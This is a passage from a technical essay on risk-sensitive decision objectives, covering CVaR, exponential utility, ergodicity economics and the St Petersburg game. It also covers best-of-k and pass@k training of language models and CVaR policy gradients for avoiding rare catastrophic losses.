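These thresholds for the upper-tail and best-of-k agents apply only if the agent must bet in every episode or in none. If it can choose at random whether to bet, the thresholds disappear. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 in 100,000. An upper-tail agent at the 5% level scores −0.82 if it always bets. If it does nothing in 5% of episodes, zeros replace the losses in its best 5%, and the score rises to 0.17. A best-of-k agent can also gain by betting occasionally, since one attempt without a bet makes its best result at least zero, even if all the other attempts lose.

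### What a losing streak shows

At p = 0.01, Long Shot gains 8.01 on average and doing nothing gains 0, so a risk-neutral agent accepts it. The mildly risk-averse agent at λ = −0.01 also accepts it, but only just. Either agent loses 99 times for each win on average and has a 37% chance of going 100 episodes without a win, so somebody watching might well mistake it for a risk-seeking agent.

An agent shows that it is risk-seeking when it accepts a bet with a worse average return than an available alternative. If the alternative is Steady, which guarantees 10, a risk-neutral agent needs at least an 11/901 chance of winning, or about 1.2%, to accept Long Shot. The actual chance is lower, so it declines, but the agent at λ = 0.01 still accepts. To recognize risk-seeking, an observer therefore has to know the odds and the agent's alternatives, and may not be able to infer either from the record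 of wins and losses.

An agent's choice also depends on what it believes about the odds. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, convert risk attitudes into subjective probabilities, meaning the chance of winning at which a risk-neutral agent would value the bet equally highly. The agent at λ = 0.01 values Long Shot at 441, as a risk-neutral agent would if it believed the chance of winning was 49% rather than the true 1%. A single choice can't distinguish a risk-seeking agent from a risk-neutral one that badly overestimates its chances. Accurate information about the odds would change only the risk-neutral agent's choice.

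### One episode or a whole lifetime

An agent that will face the same bet many times can have an objective for each episode or for the total return over all episodes, and the two objectives can lead to different choices.

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to play if Samuelson promised him 100 tosses. With 100 tosses he would need only 34 wins to finish ahead, and the chance of getting fewer is about 0.04%.

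Samuelson proved that refusing one toss but accepting 100 is inconsistent for an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the series could reach. Each toss lowers such a person's expected utility, whatever his wealth at that point, so a contract for 100 tosses lowers it 100 times. The condition about wealth is strong, and Samuelson warns against applying the theorem where it doesn't hold. Someone who would accept the toss when richer might reasonably want the series.

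Samuelson suspected that his colleague really wanted to divide the risk rather than add to it. A hundred tosses, each to win $2 or lose $1, would have done that, and any expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function will accept a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough.

Exponential utility satisfies Samuelson's condition exactly, because wealth has no effect on the agent's choices. The score for a series of independent bets is the sum of their scores. An agent with λ = 0.01 that accepts one bet with a 1 in 800,000 chance of winning will therefore accept a million of them, although its expected losses are nearly a million and its expected winnings are about 1,100.

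Under CVaR, by contrast, the agent's choice depends on whether it judges episodes one at a time or together. Lower-tail CVaR at 5% gives one episode of Long Shot a score of −1, so the agent refuses it. The agent would accept 1,000 independent episodes judged together, because the same measure gives their total a score of about 2,750. Even the unluckiest 5% of such series contain about four wins on average.

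The opposite happens with upper-tail CVaR. At odds of 1 in 10,000, an agent that scores each episode separately accepts the bet. But over 100,000 episodes, even a lucky series with 20 wins loses about 82,000 overall, so an agent that scores the total refuses. For both kinds of CVaR, a longer horizon brings the agent's choices closer to a risk-neutral agent's.

### When gains and losses multiply

Repetition has this effect because the results are added together. If they multiply instead, repetition can turn a fairly ordinary bet into a long shot. The coin bet described earlier, in which wealth grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, comes from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014). After 100 rounds of staking everything, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, while median wealth is about 0.005 times that amount. About 14% of runs end ahead. Roughly half of the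 mean comes from runs with at least 72 heads, which are about six in every million runs.

With a fixed stake, so that each round adds 0.5 or subtracts 0.4, about 86% of runs would end ahead after 100 rounds. Both versions use the same coin and have the same average gain on the first round.

Peters and Gell-Mann object to using average wealth at all when gains multiply. They argue that the average matters to a group that pools its results, but a person lives through only one sequence of events. They would have the person maximise the growth rate of wealth over time, which means finding an ergodic quantity, one whose average over many parallel runs equals its average over one long run. That quantity is the change in wealth if gains add up, and the change in the logarithm of wealth if they multiply. They say this approach needs no utility function, but one has to specify how the bet repeats.

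Suppose the agent stakes a share F of its wealth on each toss. The average change in the logarithm is

½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F)

which is highest at F = 0.25. This is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that dates from 1956. The typical run then grows by about 0.6% a round, and 69% of runs are ahead after 100 rounds. At F = 0.5 the typical run goes nowhere, and above that it shrinks.

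A growth-maximiser will take long shots if the chance of winning is high enough, and the chance it requires falls as its wealth grows. To stake 1 for a prize of 900, it needs a 2.3% chance of winning when its wealth is 10, 0.43% when its wealth is 100, and about 0.12% when its wealth is 10,000, which is close to the risk-neutral figure. It would refuse Long Shot when poor and accept it once it was richer. If it could choose its stake at Long Shot's odds, it would bet 0.89% of its wealth.

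#### The economists' reply

Economists have answered that maximising growth is the same as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, and that other utility functions are just as legitimate. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, considers the standard problem of dividing money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset returns μ on average with volatility σ, and the safe one returns r, an investor who maximises growth puts the share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. An investor with a commonly used family of utility functions chooses (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures aversion to risk, so the two agree only at γ = 1. If the risky asset returns 4% more than the safe one on average and has a volatility of 20%, the growth-maximiser invests everything in it, while an investor with γ = 4 invests a quarter.

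The best stake in the coin bet also varies with γ. It is about 12% of wealth at γ = 2 and exactly half at γ = 0.5, which is square-root utility. The agent with γ = 0.5 therefore chooses a stake that leaves its typical run no better off.

Toda also supports the title's claim by arguing that the growth approach makes few testable predictions and that its proponents haven't shown how it would handle an investor who earns and spends along the way. The first criticism seems too harsh, since Toda's own investment problem yields a testable prediction.

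Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, argue that expected utility scores a choice before the outcome is known, and that the score makes sense even if nobody receives the average. They also construct a case where following the growth criterion leads to a terrible choice. Someone starts with $10,000 and plays three rounds. Process A always divides the money by 1,000 each round. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power 200,000. A loses three powers of ten per round and B loses about 19 on average, so the growth criterion selects A. A leaves a thousandth of a cent, while B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%.

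The growth argument relies on a long run, and three rounds are too few. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, concedes that time averages mean nothing without a sequence of equivalent rounds. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that the log strategy can take a great many plays to outperform other strategies when the bets are risky, as many business ventures are.

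Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, grants that an investor who maximises expected log wealth will finish ahead of him with a probability that approaches certainty in the long run, but he still prefers to follow his own taste for risk. His earlier essay had shown why choosing whichever option is more likely to finish ahead is a poor objective. Suppose X gains 1 with probability 51% and otherwise loses 100, Y is always 0, and Z loses 1 with probability 51% and otherwise gains 100. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z, but Z beats X about 74% of the time, so the rule produces circular preferences.

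*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) defends the log strategy, partly because it maximises the median, but lists extremely large bets among the strategy's faults. For example, if a bet doubles the stake 90% of the time and loses it otherwise, an agent following the Kelly criterion stakes 80% of its wealth.

I think the economists are right that growth is one objective among many. Peters and Gell-Mann are also right that nobody can predict the outcome of a repeated bet from the odds of a single round.

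There is some evidence that people adjust to how bets combine. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which subjects' choices fitted a roughly linear utility function when gains added up and a roughly logarithmic one when they multiplied. Doctor and colleagues question the interpretation. The experimenters paid out on only 10 of 312 rounds and limited the final payment to between 0 and about $560, so the process was not truly multiplicative. Multiplied gains are also harder to judge, which could make people more cautious whatever their utility function.

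#### Training agents for growth

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, compared the two objectives in the PPO experiment mentioned earlier. They trained each agent on the coin bet for 100,000 episodes, letting it choose its stake, and then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, from a starting wealth of 100.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean over 100 runs |
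|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The agent trained to maximize the average had a lower average over 100 runs, because these were too few to include its rare successes. Over a million runs, its mean rose to about 48,010. Baumann and colleagues point out that this exceeds the other agent's mean, but that mean came from only 100 runs. The other agent's policy was also far from the best possible, since a constant stake of 25% would give a median of about 50,000 and a true mean of about 25 million.

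Risk-averse exponential utility produced a different policy in the tests, where the agent staked nothing. In theory, an agent with this utility (CARA) should stake the same amount however rich it becomes, about 25 at λ = −0.01, so its wealth would grow additively while the log agent's compounds.

The designers can choose the logarithm because they know that the gains multiply. For cases where they don't know this, Baumann and colleagues learn a transformation from data. They record a run, estimate how the size of changes in wealth depends on current wealth, and rescale wealth so that the changes are about the same size everywhere. On the coin bet, this gave a median of about 17,500. On two simple control tasks, the method helped slightly with balancing a pole and much more with a robot arm whose link length changed after training, though each comparison used only five runs.

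In their later review, Baumann and colleagues describe two other remedies. One adds an estimate of the growth rate to the usual objective, and the other makes the agent face the same choice repeatedly within a training episode, so that it experiences the compounding. They also explain that a standard alternative, maximising average reward per step over an endless run, doesn't help because it still averages over possible outcomes first. An agent using it would stake everything on the coin bet. Researchers have tried all three remedies only in fairly simple environments.

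### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The nth toss contributes (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 50 cents, to the average payout. The number of tosses has no limit, so the average is infinite.

A risk-neutral agent would therefore pay any price to play. At $100 it would profit only once in 128 games, and at $1 million about once in a million. Peters notes that people rarely offer more than $10. Upper-tail CVaR and exponential utility with a positive λ also give the game an infinite value, while lower-tail CVaR at 5% gives it a value of $1.

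One response is that nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the payouts stop at about $1 billion, the average payout falls from infinity to about $15. But the price a risk-neutral agent will pay to play then depends on the cap. It rises by 50 cents each time the largest prize doubles, even though the chance of winning that prize is tiny.

Another approach is to ignore tiny probabilities. Leaving out outcomes with a chance below one in a billion also brings the average down to about $15. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and an agent that applies it to each outcome separately can ignore too much. A 1% chance of disaster might consist of 100 million slightly different disasters, each with a chance of one in 10 billion, and the agent would ignore them all. Ignored risks also add up over time. An agent that ignores a one-in-a-billion risk at every step has a 63% chance of suffering the bad outcome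 at least once in a billion steps.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value wealth by its logarithm. By this rule, someone with $500 should pay up to about $5.50 to play the St. Petersburg game, and someone with $500,000 up to about $10.40. Peters derives the same formula by maximising the growth of wealth, without assuming anything about how people value money.

Logarithmic utility gives a finite value for this game, but not for every game. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger described payouts that grow so fast that even their average logarithm is infinite, and concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Peters replies that paying almost all of one's wealth for a ticket to Menger's game is sensible, because even the worst outcome pays more than six times that wealth.

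That reply depends on a detail of the example. Suppose the game pays nothing unless the first nine tosses are all tails, and keeps Menger's payouts after that. The average logarithm is still infinite, so the log-maximiser would give up 99.9% of its wealth for a 1 in 512 chance of winning anything. Peters accepts that a player following the growth rule would buy a ticket at any price that can't bankrupt them, but assumes that the player can repeat equivalent games as often as desired, so this defence doesn't apply to somebody who can play only once.

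An upper limit on utility solves the problem for every game of this kind, because a tiny chance of even the largest prize can add only a tiny amount to the average utility. The risk-averse exponential agent has such a limit, and at λ = −0.05 it would pay about $2.93 for the St Petersburg game.

The drawback of an upper limit on utility is that the agent becomes almost indifferent to improvements near the limit. Suppose its utility for a gain of x is x/(x + 1,000), which never reaches 1. It then prefers a sure 100,000 to a 99% chance of any prize, even one billions of times larger. An upper limit also doesn't limit the influence of losses. If utility has no lower limit, a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome can still dominate every decision. If it has one, an agent close to that limit has little utility left to lose, so it may accept a serious risk of a much worse disaster for a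 modest gain.

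## Training language models for their best attempt

People often ask a language model for many attempts and use only the best one. For example, a programmer can ask for 100 solutions, run the tests on each, and keep one that passes.

Training usually aims to raise the average score of a single attempt, which can conflict with raising the best score among many attempts. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a coding model with GRPO, a standard method that compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. On a set of contest problems, the share solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained model wrote less varied programs and almost never produced some correct solutions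 that the original model had occasionally written.

The mismatch is worse when the goal is a discovery. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a graphics-chip program whose best known version takes 2,000 microseconds. Cutting that to 1,900 may require a breakthrough, but a reward of one divided by the runtime would rise by only about 5%. Replacing a failed program with another 2,000-microsecond one would raise the average reward across a model's attempts 19 times as much as improving a 2,000-microsecond program to 1,900.

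### Weights from the exponential objective

A language model gives every possible attempt y a probability π(y). Policy-gradient training samples some attempts, gives each a weight, and adjusts the model so that attempts with positive weights become more likely and those with negative weights less likely. When the objective is the average reward, the weight is the attempt's reward minus the average.

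Exponential utility leads to different weights. The papers on language models write β for the coefficient called λ in earlier sections, and here it is always positive:

J = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

The average inside the logarithm is the sum of π(y) exp(βR(y)) over all attempts. The gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the gradient of ln π(y), so the gradient of the sum is E[exp(βR) ∇ln π]. Differentiating the logarithm then divides this by E[exp(βR)], which gives

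∇J = (1/β) E[w ∇ln π], where w = exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)]

The weights w average 1. Trainers usually subtract 1 from each, which leaves the gradient the same on average, because probabilities sum to 1 and so giving every attempt the same weight contributes zero on average. As β approaches zero, (w − 1)/β approaches the ordinary weight, which is the reward minus the average reward.

Suppose a batch has four attempts, with scores of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. Using the batch to estimate the average gives these values of w:

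| | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| β = 5 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.43 | 2.36 |
| β = 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 3.52 |

At β = 5, the update makes the top two attempts more likely. At β = 20, the second-best attempt has a weight below 1, so the update makes it less likely, even though its score is well above the batch average of 0.6.

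### Escaping a mediocre answer

In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give another reason to use these weights. A language model starts this kind of training with most of its probability already on a few kinds of answer, and ordinary training can get stuck there. The researchers built a toy problem with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action had a reward of 1, but the policy started out concentrated on a lesser peak with a reward of 0.6. It stayed there when trained for the average reward or with β below about 4, and found the best action when β was 4 or more.

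Suppose, for example, that three answers have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities of 1%, 70% and 29%. The average reward is 0.43, so ordinary training raises the logits of the first two answers. But it raises the second far more because the model gives that answer so often, and one update with a learning rate of 1 makes the best answer about 5% less likely. With exponential weights, the best answer instead becomes 0.5% more likely at β = 5 and 8% more likely at β = 20.

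At β = 100 the gain falls back to 1.6%. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gain always falls eventually as β grows, because the weight on the best answer can't exceed one divided by its probability, here 100, while the factor 1/β keeps shrinking the update. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave out that factor, but they found that a large β made training unstable early on. When nearly all the weight falls on one attempt in a batch, the update depends on that attempt's details, including accidental ones.

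In both examples the rewards are fixed, so the best policy under either objective is to give the best answer every time. β affects only how training reaches that policy.

### Weights for the best of k

The simplest way to train for max@k is to sample k attempts and give each one the best score in the group. The resulting gradient is correct on average but very noisy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this problem "hitchhiking" in *RSPO*. If 10% of a model's answers are correct and k is 8, a wrong answer has a 52% chance of being grouped with at least one correct answer and receiving the same reward.

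A better method gives each attempt credit only for what it adds. We can subtract the best score among the other k − 1 attempts from the group's best score, because that number doesn't depend on the attempt in question and so doesn't change the gradient on average. What remains is the amount by which the attempt beats all the others, or zero if it doesn't. The gradient is then

k E[s(y) ∇ln π(y)]

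where s(y) is the average of that improvement over random groups of k − 1 other attempts. A program can estimate s(y) by going through all the groups it can form from one batch. For the same four attempts:

| | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| k = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

For example, at k = 2 the attempt that scored 0.9 beats the others by 0.9, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.43.

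None of these weights is negative, and researchers disagree about whether that is good. Zhang and colleagues think it makes training more stable, because with negative weights a model can keep lowering the log-probability of a bad answer without limit. Jiang and colleagues tested Walder and Karkhanis's earlier method, which uses only positive weights, and found that it did worse than GRPO on average. They blame the lack of negative weights, which made the model's answers lose variety quickly.

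*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to make the weights sum to zero in every batch without biasing the gradient. For each attempt, the method takes the average best score over groups that contain it and subtracts the average over groups that leave it out. At k = 2, the four attempts get −0.17, −0.17, 0.10 and 0.23, so the update now discourages the attempt that scored 0.5. On a small Llama model, the estimated gradient noise ended 77.4% lower than with Walder and Karkhanis's method. Pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher on that model and 5.2% higher on a Qwen model. Tests by Jiang's and Takashiro's groups both favour negative weights, although Zhang and colleagues also got good results without them.

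Risk-seeking search is older than language models. Jiang and colleagues trace the exponential objective to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. In symbolic regression, where a program looks for a formula that fits data, Petersen and colleagues trained a network on only the top few percent of the formulas it proposed, which amounts to maximising upper-tail CVaR. AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, learned a distribution of returns and scored positions by its upper quantiles.

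### Training on a single open problem

In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced TTT-Discover, which uses the exponential objective to train a model on one open problem at a time and returns the best solution found during training. They trained a small set of weights added to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps. At each step, the model made 512 attempts in eight groups of 64. A run cost about $500.

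Each group starts from an earlier solution and tries to improve it. The selection rule favours solutions that have led to a high score and solutions that the program has rarely tried. The rule uses the best score reached from each solution, whereas similar rules in earlier work used the average.

The method also adjusts β for each group. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose a fixed value, since a large β destabilised early training and a small one had little effect later, when improvements were tiny. They increase β until the weights differ from equal weights by ln 2 on a standard measure called KL divergence, which is the same difference as splitting all the weight equally among half of the attempts. In the batch of four above, this sets β to about 7.7 and the weights to 0.00, 0.06, 1.25 and 2.69. If the gaps between the scores were ten times smaller, β would be ten times larger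 and the weights would be the same. Small improvements therefore remain important late in training, but no single exponential utility function describes the whole run.

As a baseline, they took the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training, which matches the 50 steps of 512.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
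| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

In the mathematics problems, the model writes code that constructs a function, and the function proves a bound on an unknown constant. Anyone can check the bound by evaluating the function. The Erdős problem, from 1955, concerns ways of splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets. On this problem, sampling from the model without the training also beat the earlier record, and achieved more than a third of the total improvement.

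A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and TriMul is an operation used in predicting protein structures. The earlier results are the best human entries in a public competition. The reward measured speed only on the H100 chip, but on the A100 chip the program was also about twice as fast as the best human entry.

The method set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality or on a second kernel task, and it tied the best known results in packing circles into a square. It would have won two past programming contests, although in one it started from a strong existing program and would have won by about 0.01%. In removing noise from measurements of single cells, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best standard method and 0.70 for an evolutionary search that used the same model without training. An expert reviewer warned that better scores on such metrics may not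 lead to new biological insights.

These were records as of January 2026, and others may have passed them since.

#### How much the objective contributed

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the H100 task with parts of the method removed. They measured all runtimes with their own evaluator, which gave slightly different times from the competition's.

| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Best runtime, microseconds |
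|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training | no | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference, cutting the runtime from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds without any training. Training for the average cut only another 75 microseconds. Training with the exponential objective and adaptive β instead cut 858, which brought the program below the best human time of 1,371. But without earlier solutions to build on, the choice of objective hardly mattered. These results are good evidence that the exponential objective helped on this task, though they come from one kernel with one reported result per setting. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also say that more tuning might have improved the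 weaker versions.

### When answers are only right or wrong

Many training tasks in mathematics and programming give a reward of either 1 or 0, so max@k becomes pass@k. As a function of the success rate p on a prompt, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is concave, so each further gain in p adds less than the one before. Its slope is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

and Zhang and colleagues show that this is also the weight each right answer gets in the gradient.

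With right-or-wrong rewards, the exponential objective equals (1/β) ln(1 + p(exp(β) − 1)), which is also concave. The table shows how much each objective rises per unit increase in the success rate.

| Success rate on the prompt | Average | Pass@8 | Exponential, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.47 |

Pass@8 gives a prompt more weight than the average does when the success rate is below about 26%, and less when it is higher. With 16 attempts per prompt, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the weight is exactly zero once ten answers are right, so the model learns nothing more from that prompt. Under the exponential objective, an easy prompt keeps some weight.

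On a single prompt, pass@k and the average success rate (pass@1) have the same best policy, because both rise with the success probability p. They can disagree when a model has to trade success on one prompt against success on another. Suppose one policy solves two prompts 90% and 10% of the time, and another solves them 60% and 30% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1 (50% against 45%), but the second has the higher pass@8 (about 97% against 78%) because it rarely fails eight times in a row on either prompt.

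Neither objective can help with a prompt that the model never solves. If the success rate is 1% and the model makes 16 attempts, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail. The attempts then get equal scores, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

#### Is this risk-seeking?

Zhang and colleagues call their method risk-seeking, as do Jiang and colleagues. The term fits when rewards can take many values, because training for max@k can then produce a policy with a lower average reward, just as max@2 ranks Long Shot above Steady.

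The term "risk-seeking" fits right-or-wrong rewards much less well. On a single prompt, two policies can differ only in their success rate, so there is no choice between a safe return and a gamble with a lower average. Across prompts, pass@k favours an even spread. It ranks a 50% success rate on each of two prompts far above 100% on one and 0% on the other, although the averages are equal. This is because pass@k is a concave function of the success rate, and concavity normally indicates risk aversion.

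Jiang and colleagues' exponential objective shifts effort to hard prompts because it takes the logarithm separately for each prompt before averaging over prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards, an agent with a single exponential utility for the whole process, including the random choice of prompt, would rank policies by their average accuracy, exactly as a risk-neutral agent does. In this setting, these methods are more accurately described as giving extra weight to hard prompts.

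The distinction affects what we can predict about a trained model. If training gives extra weight to hard mathematics problems, we have little reason to expect the model to gamble with money. Training on graded scores, where the model is repeatedly rewarded for approaches with a worse average score, is at least somewhat closer to teaching it to gamble.

### What happens to pass@1

Jiang and colleagues replaced the weights in GRPO with exponential ones and trained five models on mathematics problems. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 over six benchmarks, in percent, for three of the models.

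| Model | Before training | GRPO | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Here pass@32 improved with almost no loss in pass@1. On the 7B model, two methods that train directly for pass@k had a higher pass@32, at 51.0% and 49.8%, but a slightly lower pass@1 than GRPO. Jiang and colleagues attribute their method's better pass@1 to the exponential objective, which still gives weight to easy prompts. They recommend β = 2 because, with larger values, the model solved more of the training problems at least once but its average reward rose more slowly.

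Training with exponential weights still made performance worse on some easy problems. For the 7B model, 3% of prompts went from always solved under GRPO to usually solved with exponential weights, and 1% went the other way. Another 8% went from never solved to sometimes solved, while 3% went the other way.

Bagirov and colleagues used graded rewards to train their coding model for max@k, with eight attempts per problem. The scores are the average share of tests passed by a single attempt and by the best of 128 attempts.

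| Training | CodeContests, max@1 / max@128 | LiveCodeBench, max@1 / max@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 / 0.710 | 0.266 / 0.598 |
| Average reward, one pass through the data | 0.401 / 0.701 | 0.343 / 0.608 |
| Average reward, four passes | 0.404 / 0.703 | 0.347 / 0.627 |
| Max@k, one pass | 0.370 / 0.718 | 0.338 / 0.616 |

On CodeContests, max@k training gave the best max@128 but a lower max@1 than ordinary training. Its max@128 was less than one percentage point above the untrained model's, however, and on LiveCodeBench four passes of ordinary training did better on both measures. Bagirov and colleagues found that their method significantly beat rival max@k methods on four of five benchmarks, but that comparison did not include ordinary training. On CodeContests, all four rivals ended with a lower max@128 than the untrained model.

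Graded rewards also mattered in their setting. When a program earned a reward only for passing every test, ordinary training cut pass@1 on CodeContests from 21.1% to 9.2%.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with k set to 1, 2, 4 and 8. The version trained at a given k tended to have the best pass@k. For example, on a set of competition problems, the version trained at k = 1 had the best pass@1 and the one trained at k = 8 had the best pass@8. Zhang and colleagues recommend training with the k that people will use in practice, but the two may not need to match closely. Takashiro and colleagues trained with k = 2 and saw their largest gains over other methods at moderate to large k, while GRPO remained competitive at very small k.

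Several research groups have reported that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fall behind their untrained versions when k is large. Some take this to mean that such training only makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. Zhang and colleagues reply that these models were trained for k = 1, so a poor result at large k is unsurprising. Results from Jiang and colleagues partly support this reply. Their method beat the untrained model at large k for three of the five models. For the other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat GRPO but not the untrained model.

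### Keeping the attempts varied

A model that trains on its best attempts may soon produce little other than attempts like them. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) sorted the successful programs from a small version of TTT-Discover by the kind of algorithm each program used. By the end of training, 82% to 93% of the successful programs for each of four problems used the same kind of algorithm.

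Riaz and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to training for the average reward, but the version that lost its variety used exponential weights with adaptive β. A risk-seeking objective therefore doesn't prevent the problem and may even speed it up. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that larger values of k in pass@k training kept answers more varied. One likely reason for the difference is that the pass@k weight fades once a model solves a prompt often enough, whereas adaptive β rises as the scores get closer together, so the pressure towards the current best answers continues.

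Two papers from 2026 add a bonus for exploration. Riaz and colleagues train five sets of added weights on the same base model and reward attempts where the five disagree about what to write next. This disagreement measures how much the model doesn't know, so the bonus steers it towards things it could still learn. They had to force the five sets to stay different, because otherwise the disagreement almost vanished within two rounds of training.

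The bonus raised the best score on three of the four problems and lowered it slightly on the fourth. On circle packing, the run with the bonus matched the best known result after 384 attempts. But these were small runs, with an 8-billion-parameter model, 64 attempts per step and a single random seed. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the best bound was about 1.561, far from the 1.503 that the full-size TTT-Discover reached.

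Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward surprise instead in *CURIO*. A small network learns to predict the language model's next internal state, and the model gets a bonus that depends on how wrong the prediction was, but only where it wrote something other than its most likely next word or symbol. They compared this with the same training without the bonus at three model sizes, averaging three runs for each. Results with the bonus were better on five of six mathematics problems and equal on the sixth. With the largest model, the score on a problem about Hadamard matrices rose from 0.785 to 0.928, but most other gains were small.

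The comparison somewhat favours the bonus, because Feng and colleagues chose its strength for most of the problems by trying several values on those same problems. The largest value did worse than no bonus on some of them. They also acknowledge that a transition can be surprising without leading to a better solution.

Their largest model averaged 0.380880 on the Erdős problem and 1.50315 on the first autocorrelation inequality over three runs. Both averages are slightly worse than TTT-Discover's best results from January, 0.380876 and 1.50287, but averaging three runs is a stricter test than taking a single best result.

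## Training agents to avoid rare catastrophic losses

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short path along a cliff edge or a longer path inland. The short path returns −100 if the robot falls and 10 otherwise, and the long path always returns 8. If the chance of a fall is p, the short path returns 10 − 110p on average. A risk-neutral robot therefore takes the short path whenever p is below 1/55.

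A robot that maximises lower-tail CVaR at the 5% level counts only its worst 5% of trips. When p is below 5%, falls make up p/0.05 of those trips, so the short path scores 10 − 2,200p. The robot takes it only if p is below 1 in 1,100, a threshold 20 times stricter. At p = 1% the short path averages 8.9, so the cautious robot gives up 0.9 per trip to avoid one fall per hundred trips.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, tested planning programs on a similar problem in a grid, where wind had a 2% chance of dragging the agent off a cliff from a windy cell. A standard planner fell in about 4% of runs, and two planners that used CVaR never fell. These programs could simulate the grid any number of times before moving. The problem is harder for an agent that learns from its own episodes, because it rarely sees the events that matter most.

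### The CVaR policy gradient

The standard way to train such an agent, which Tamar and colleagues published in 2015, changes ordinary policy-gradient training in only a few places. At the 5% level, with a batch of 100 episodes, it works as follows:

1. Run 100 episodes with the current policy and sort them by return.
2. Find the 5% quantile q, which is the fifth-lowest return.
3. Discard every episode that returned more than q.
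4. Give each remaining episode the weight R − q, which is zero or negative.
5. Make the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to the weights.

For a batch of N episodes at level α, the estimated gradient is

(1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ln π(i), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q

where ∇ln π(i) is the change to the policy that would make the actions of episode i more likely.

The formula follows from another way of writing CVaR, which Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give as

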